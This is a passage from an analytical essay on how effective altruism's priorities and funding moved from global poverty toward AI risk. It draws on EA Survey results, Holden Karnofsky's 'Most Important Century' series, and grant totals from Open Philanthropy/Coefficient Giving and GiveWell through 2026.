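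The origin of "near-termist" is less clear. Karnofsky (2018) used it that January in *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy* for some of the "worldviews" among which the funder might divide its money, and the EA Newsletter (2018) repeated "long-termist and near-termist" ten days later. The term was later applied to people, some of whom disliked it. Reinstein (2022), in *Can we agree on a better name than 'near-termist'?*, called it negative and inaccurate. He quoted Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who said that hardly anyone defends the idea that helping people sooner is better in itself. Many "near-termists" have other reasons for their priorities, such as a person-affecting view.

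The longtermist label fits AI work no better, because the main claim is that AI might cause human extinction within 20 to 40 years, as Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?* points out. MacAskill himself accepted that someone could prioritize existential risk for the sake of the present generation alone.

### What the surveys found

The EA Survey is a voluntary online questionnaire that asks members how much priority each cause should get, from no resources to top priority. Hurford and Barnett (2017) used it to test the claim by Plant and others that people join because of poverty and later move on to AI. They matched the responses of 184 people who had answered in both 2015 and 2017. For each cause, they counted the people who had come to see it as a top or near-top priority and subtracted those who no longer did. The net change was −8 for poverty, +29 for AI, +14 for other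 far-future causes and −13 for politics.

These are numbers of people, not percentages. Hurford and Barnett's percentages also allow a count of who moved a cause into or out of first place:

| Change from 2015 to 2017, among 184 people | Raised it | Lowered it | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty as a top or near-top priority | 9 | 17 | −8 |
| Poverty as the top priority | 11 | 35 | −24 |
| AI as a top or near-top priority | 36 | 7 | +29 |
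| AI as the top priority | 24 | 13 | +11 |

More people therefore moved poverty out of first place than the figure of −8 suggests, but at least 18 of the 35 who did so still kept it near the top. In the 2017 survey as a whole, 601 people called poverty the top priority, compared with 237 for AI and 150 for other far-future causes.

Poverty remained the most popular single cause for several years, partly because the EA Survey split the long-term future into several options. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* also asked members to choose one broad cause, and 41% chose the long-term future, more than any other. In *EA Survey 2020*, poverty still had the highest average rating, but support for it had fallen over time, while support for AI and animal welfare had risen.

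By 2022, AI risk and global poverty were members' joint top priorities. In *EA Survey*, Elsey and Moss grouped about 3,000 respondents by which causes they rated highest. Of these, 38% gave their highest rating only to a longtermist cause, 21% only to a near-termist one, 26% to both and 16% to neither. The method slightly favours longtermism, because it counted five causes as longtermist and only three as near-termist, and put animal welfare and climate change in neither group. While 64% gave a longtermist cause their highest rating, only 46% agreed that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good, so many people evidently supported those causes without accepting strong longtermism.

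In the 2024 survey of about 1,850 people, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% called global health and poverty one. About 70% rated each as at least a near-top priority. *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (Ballan, 2026) reports how respondents would divide the movement's resources. On average, they gave 36.6% to near-term human causes, 35.0% to longtermist causes and 24.3% to near-term animal causes, so near-term causes received more than half. These figures are approximate, because with the 10% for everything else, the published averages add up to 106%.

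The averages hide a large difference between members who described themselves as highly engaged in the movement and those who did not:

| | Highly engaged | Less engaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: highest rating only to a longtermist cause | 47% | 26% |
| 2022: highest rating only to a near-termist cause | 13% | 31% |
| 2024: average share of resources for longtermist causes | 38.9% | 29.7% |
| 2024: average share for near-term human causes | 29.6% | 45.8% |

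This is roughly the gap Plant described between the people a newcomer meets first and those who shape the movement. Todd came to a similar view in *New data suggests the leaders priorities represent the core* (2020), finding that the priorities of attendees at the invitation-only Leaders Forum matched those of the most engaged half of the community, perhaps 1,000 to 2,000 people. But in *EA Leaders Forum survey on EA priorities data and analysis*, the organisers acknowledged that the event leaned towards longtermism and that its guests did not represent the whole movement. A reader of the 2022 results added that the organisers had historically not invited people who promoted global health.

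### Persuasion, recruitment or departure?

A survey author gave three explanations in a comment on *EA Survey 2018 Series*. Members might change their minds as they become more involved, supporters of less favoured causes might drop out, or another factor might draw people to both AI and deeper involvement.

The most direct evidence is for members changing their minds. Hurford and Barnett's panel followed the same individuals, so a different mix of members can't explain the shifts it found. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they had changed cause since joining, and 57% of those who named their old cause had left global poverty. More than half of the people who chose the long-term future had switched since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose poverty. These answers depend on memory and don't show why people switched. Some may have found the arguments convincing, others may have reacted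 to progress in AI, and others may have switched for jobs and approval, as Plant feared.

The evidence on recruitment is more mixed. In 2015 newcomers favoured global poverty less than veterans did, but by 2017 they favoured it more, so recruitment in those two years probably slowed the shift towards AI. It may have contributed to the shift later. The 2018 survey found that people who came through Giving What We Can were more likely to put poverty first, while those who came through 80,000 Hours leaned towards AI, and 80,000 Hours was becoming a larger source of new members. What the movement advertises also affects who joins. In a supplementary survey of about 600 people in 2023 and 2024, almost a third thought they probably would not have joined if the movement had not been significantly engaged with the causes they cared about most at the time.

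The share of respondents who were highly engaged also rose, from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, which by itself would raise the average rating for AI. But AI's rating rose among both the highly engaged and the less engaged, so this can't be the whole explanation. The measure of engagement is also biased, since someone who works for an ordinary health charity and never attends the movement's events may count as less engaged, however committed they are. The survey team accepted that engagement is not the same as commitment, but found that people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge also leaned towards longtermist causes.

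Departures are the hardest to measure, because people who leave rarely answer the survey. The 2018 commenter knew many people who talked of leaving because other causes had more status, but none who had left. Plant did know people who had decided not to come back, particularly because of the talk about the far future. One commenter asked him whether hearing about the far future at the start would have kept such people or only made them leave sooner. If they would have left sooner, moral inclusivity would make the movement more honest without keeping more poverty supporters in it.

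The survey also doesn't draw a random sample of members, because nobody has a full list of them, and anyone can answer. In 2017 the organisers spread the link through groups and blogs that included 80,000 Hours and Slate Star Codex, whose readers may have been unusually interested in AI. They also let earlier respondents take a shorter version about donations (McGeoch and Hurford, 2017, *EA Survey 2017 Series*). This may be one reason the panel had only 184 people. Between 2022 and 2024 the number of respondents fell by more than a third, and the results can't show whether the missing people had left the movement or just skipped the questionnaire.

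## Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" series and where the money went

Members' opinions affect the budget less than the surveys might suggest, because two organisations that Holden Karnofsky co-founded handle most of the money. According to figures Moore (2026) compiled for Giving What We Can in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*, GiveWell and Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) moved roughly three-quarters of the total for 2025.

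### From critic to advocate

Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about AI in 2007, GiveWell's first year. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (Open Philanthropy, 2016), he recalled finding the subject fascinating but doubting that it deserved money. He assumed that important topics attract experts, and that if computer scientists ignored the institute that became MIRI, they probably had good reasons. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors.

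Karnofsky (2012) set out his objections on LessWrong. The institute hoped to design an AI with provably safe goals. He thought that even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof, the chance of disaster would be above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He thought it would be safer to build an advanced AI as a "tool" that recommends actions, as Google Maps recommends a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it, than as an "agent" that carries them out. He complained that the institute had hardly discussed the difference, and suspected that donors would help its mission more by withholding their money. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a biographical page on the AI Alignment Forum, the critique became LessWrong's most-upvoted article up to then.

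Over the next three years he gave up his assumption about experts. He moved to San Francisco in 2013, met people who worked in machine learning, and got the impression that their colleagues had little interest in the institute's arguments but no particular rebuttal to them. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Stuart Russell agreed with its central worry, and none of the AI researchers whose reactions he saw used the tool argument. New training methods also made agents look easier to build than he had thought. A conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the experts had no hidden counterargument.

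The lack of a rebuttal shows only that one reason for dismissing the danger was mistaken, not that the danger is real. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) called his move from sceptic to advocate "a major factor" in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund AI safety and effective altruism organisations. He still saw a strong case for preferring charities with good feedback, such as those GiveWell recommended.

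### The argument of the series

In 2021, while helping to run Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that this could be the most important century in human history. *The Most Important Century* (Karnofsky, 2021) gives a roadmap of eleven posts, and *The "most important century" blog post series* (Cold Takes) summarizes them.

Karnofsky began with economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember, but this can't continue for another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy would become about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and the galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms. Growth must therefore slow down, collapse, or speed up until it reaches some limit. Ordinary growth could still last for many centuries, so the case for this century in particular depends on AI.

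For most of history, Karnofsky argued, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. In his illustration, eight people have one idea each, and each idea multiplies eight units of food by 1.5:

8 × 1.5⁸ ≈ 205

The food now supports 205 people, who have 205 ideas. This loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when extra wealth began to make people richer instead of more numerous. Karnofsky used the name PASTA (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement) for AI that could do all the work of science and invention. PASTA would restore the loop, because extra wealth could pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas. Standard growth models then predict infinite productivity within this century. That is impossible in a real economy, so at most the models support a period of extremely fast growth.

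Karnofsky put the chance of such transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He relied mainly on "biological anchors", a method that uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation training such an AI would take. In 2021 no AI model was even 1% as big as a human brain, measured by the computations it performed. By 2100, he expected, developers could afford to train brain-sized models on extremely difficult tasks, or even to match all the computation that animal brains have ever done. A survey of AI researchers gave similar dates, but he acknowledged that AI forecasting was not yet a field with an expert consensus.

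He then argued that the results could last. Advanced technology might allow "digital people", conscious minds made of software, whose civilisation could spread through the galaxy and remain stable for billions of years. It might be free of disease and poverty or entrench a few people's absolute power. AI systems with goals of their own might take control instead. He concluded that the world should give far more attention to these possibilities. But he issued a "call to vigilance" rather than a call to action, because he found it hard to say which actions would help.

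Most of this does not require longtermism:

| Claim | Does it need longtermism? |
|---|---|
| Present growth cannot last 10,000 years | No |
| AI could make growth explosive | No |
| Such AI is more likely than not by 2100 | No |
| The outcome could last for billions of years | Not to be true, but its moral weight depends on how much future people count |
| AI deserves far more attention | No, if it could kill or enrich people alive now |
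| This is the most important century of all | In practice yes, since most of the lives at stake are in the future |

Most people alive in 2021 could expect to live until about 2060, so the forecast matters even on a person-affecting view. But Karnofsky left open how much a donation could reduce the danger, so the series can't settle whether the next dollar should go to reducing AI risk or to malaria nets.

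### Vague claims and full automation

A critic on the EA Forum complained that Karnofsky never defined "importance" or explained how to compare two centuries. Only late in the series did Karnofsky estimate the probability that the title claim was true in some sense, which he put at 15–30%. The critic also thought Karnofsky had not dealt with the low starting odds. If civilisation lasts a billion years, it will contain ten million centuries, so a century picked at random has a 1 in 10 million chance of being the most important. Karnofsky said this argument had been his biggest source of hesitation, but he answered that this century is already unusual, partly because of its rapid growth. The critic replied that Karnofsky had not shown why fast growth makes transformative AI more likely.

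The critic is right about the title, and Karnofsky partly conceded the point when he wrote that he would stand by the general idea even if this century turned out not to be the most important. But his dated forecasts are precise enough to check, and the critic did not say which were wrong. Later progress has favoured people who expected advanced AI soon. Alexander Berger used to oversee Open Philanthropy's global health work and doubted that AI was as important as his colleagues thought. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he admitted that people who expected advanced AI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had.

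Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in "most important century"*, himself identified full automation as the weakest part of the argument. If AI did 90% of research instantly but people still did the other 10% at their old speed, research would become ten times as fast, but adding more AI systems would not speed it up further, and the feedback loop would stall. Karnofsky expected full automation because he forecast that developers would be able to afford to train brain-sized models on very hard tasks. That forecast makes broad ability plausible, but it does not show that AI could take over every step of research, including slow physical experiments. Still, incomplete automation would weaken the case for explosive growth more than the case for safety work, since an AI could be dangerous before it could do everything a scientist does.

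### Did the series push the movement towards AI?

The shift towards AI began long before the series. According to Open Philanthropy, GiveWell staff were discussing AI with people at MIRI by 2011. Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015 and made it a priority in 2016, and surveys showed members of the effective altruism movement moving towards AI between 2015 and 2017. Karnofsky wrote that he had "few-to-no claims to originality" and credited Open Philanthropy's researchers, along with Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others.

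The series gave newcomers the whole argument in one place, written by someone known for evidence-backed charity. A month after the roadmap appeared, Ezra Klein interviewed Karnofsky for his podcast, though The New York Times' *Transcript* (2021) introduces him as a co-founder of GiveWell who explores the ethics of charitable giving. The EA Forum critic recalled discussing drafts of the series with other new research scholars at the Future of Humanity Institute, many of whom seemed to accept them readily. The critic later saw people recommend the series as an introduction to AI safety.

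This shows that people read the series, mostly those already close to the movement, but not that it changed their careers or donations. Any later increase in interest would also be hard to attribute to the series, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. Karnofsky's own change of mind by 2016 is much more clearly connected to grants. By 2021, his wife, Daniela Amodei, had recently co-founded Anthropic. That is a reason to examine his argument carefully, but he had adopted its main concerns years before the company existed.

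### Grants up to 2022

80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruism's donors gave $416 million in 2019. Global health received $185 million (44%), farmed animals $55 million, biosecurity $41 million and AI $40 million (10%). *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of public grant records, shows global health receiving about 63% of the $2.6 billion in grants since 2012. AI was therefore a substantial cause before the series appeared, but much smaller than global health.

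The tally recorded $139.5 million for longtermist causes in 2022 by about August. Of that, $97 million came from the Future Fund, a new donor financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November.

Open Philanthropy's support for the programmes GiveWell recommends was much less steady:

| Period | Open Philanthropy's support for GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|
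| 2020 | $100 million |
| 2021 | $300 million |
| 2022 and 2023 | tentative plan for $500 million a year |
| 2023 to 2025 | $100 million a year |
| 2026, as announced in December 2025 | $175 million |
| 2026, as revised in July 2026 | $1 billion |

The commitment for 2023 was $400 million below the plan, which looks like the displacement Matthews feared. A forum commenter partly blamed FTX's collapse. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) gives three reasons why the funder had raised its standard for global health grants by then: its assets had fallen, it had found more cost-effective opportunities, and it had shifted allocations within its portfolio. Only the third could mean that money moved to AI, and the post does not name the causes that received more.

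AI spending was also too small to explain the whole gap. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the funder's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field at $168 million. Even if all of it had come from GiveWell's share, it would account for less than half of the $400 million. Some of the rest may have stayed in global health, since Open Philanthropy also funded medical research and work against lead poisoning.

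### Who gave to what in 2025

AI grants grew quickly the next year. Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above its 2024 total, and its technical AI safety grants rose from $46 million to $157 million. Moore estimated that about 50% of the movement's money went to global health in 2025 and about 30% to catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. His rounded percentages imply roughly these amounts:

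| 2025 | All causes | Global health | Catastrophic risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1,000 million | $350 million | $500 million |
| GiveWell and other organisations | $980 million | $690 million | $100 million |
| Total | $2,000 million | $1,000 million | $600 million |

The share of funding going to catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to about 30% in 2025. The increase came from Coefficient. Excluding Coefficient's funding, their share fell from 20% to 10%, while global health's rose from 60% to 70%.

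The 2024 figure may be too low, however. Twenty percent of that year's $1.2 billion is $240 million, but Coefficient's $168 million for AI and the roughly $120 million that others gave to catastrophic risks total about $288 million, even without Coefficient's biosecurity grants. The true rise was therefore probably smaller.

Funding for both causes grew compared with the 2019 estimate. Global health went from $185 million to about $1 billion, and catastrophic risks, including AI, from $92 million to about $600 million. These amounts are not adjusted for inflation, and the two estimates differ somewhat in what counts as part of the movement.

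### Why the totals disagree

Moore's figure for global health counts donations to the charity evaluator GiveWell, so it includes money that GiveWell had not yet granted. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* shows that donations rose by 49%, from $415 million to $616 million, while the amount GiveWell directed to programmes rose by only 8%, from $397 million to $427 million.

The $616 million also includes $100 million from Coefficient. Adding the two organisations' published totals therefore counts that money twice, an error that Moore and the 2022 tally avoid. GiveWell uses a February-to-January year and counts multi-year grants in full when it commits the money, so its annual totals do not match calendar-year spending.

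Estimates also differ in scope. 80,000 Hours counted every grant in Open Philanthropy's database, including those for criminal justice reform, and added guesses for undocumented donors, while the tally left both out. Moore had no 2025 figures from several funders, including Macroscopic Ventures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, so he may have missed some AI money. The downloaded database kept only one label per grant and listed an AI grant of more than $13 million only under "longtermism", which led a reader of the tally to calculate that Open Philanthropy had given AI only $1.8 million in 2022.

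A November 2025 update to the tally shows how easily such problems can create a false trend. Its author first wrote that global health was being squeezed to support AI and other longtermist work. The author had estimated the 2025 figure by doubling the grants GiveWell had published for the first half of the year. Readers pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $155 million more than that, and that Open Philanthropy's database might lack half of its 2025 grants for catastrophic risks. After adding more data, the author withdrew the finding. GiveWell now appeared to be holding steady, though growing more slowly than the movement as a whole. One reader also noted that in the original data, longtermist funding fell more than global health funding from 2022 to 2024, by 13% compared with 9%.

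### The billion dollars of 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, which had cut its support for GiveWell three years earlier, made its largest commitment yet. The funder's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the decision mainly by the prospect of more money later, both from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and from other donors. If future donors will fund the cheapest ways to save lives, it makes sense to spend more now, while saving a life costs less, and to help charities grow enough to use the later money.

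AI was a secondary reason to spend a fixed global health budget sooner. Coefficient and Good Ventures generally expect that transformative AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that poor countries need less aid. The belief that Karnofsky defended in 2021 can therefore also increase present spending on the poor.

Some of this money has already reached programmes. In August Coefficient Giving announced its largest grant ever, $276 million for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, including $64 million from GiveWell. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports more than $400 million in grants in the first half of 2026, about as much as in all of 2025. GiveWell expects the year's total to approach or exceed $1 billion.

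On the EA Forum, Dalva reversed the old complaint that AI would crowd out global poverty, arguing that AI, biosecurity and several other causes offered much better returns than global health. Someone replied that Coefficient had so much more to give away that the billion for global health might not reduce funding for those causes. Coefficient is also expanding its AI grants, though Berger had written in March that it still faced some zero-sum choices between causes.

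Coefficient Giving describes the $1 billion as a one-off surge. In *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026), it extends the faster giving to the rest of its global health and wellbeing work in 2026 and 2027, but warns that the future donations it is counting on may never arrive. Those donations depend on the price of some very volatile assets, how much of that wealth the owners give away, and whether they give it to global health.
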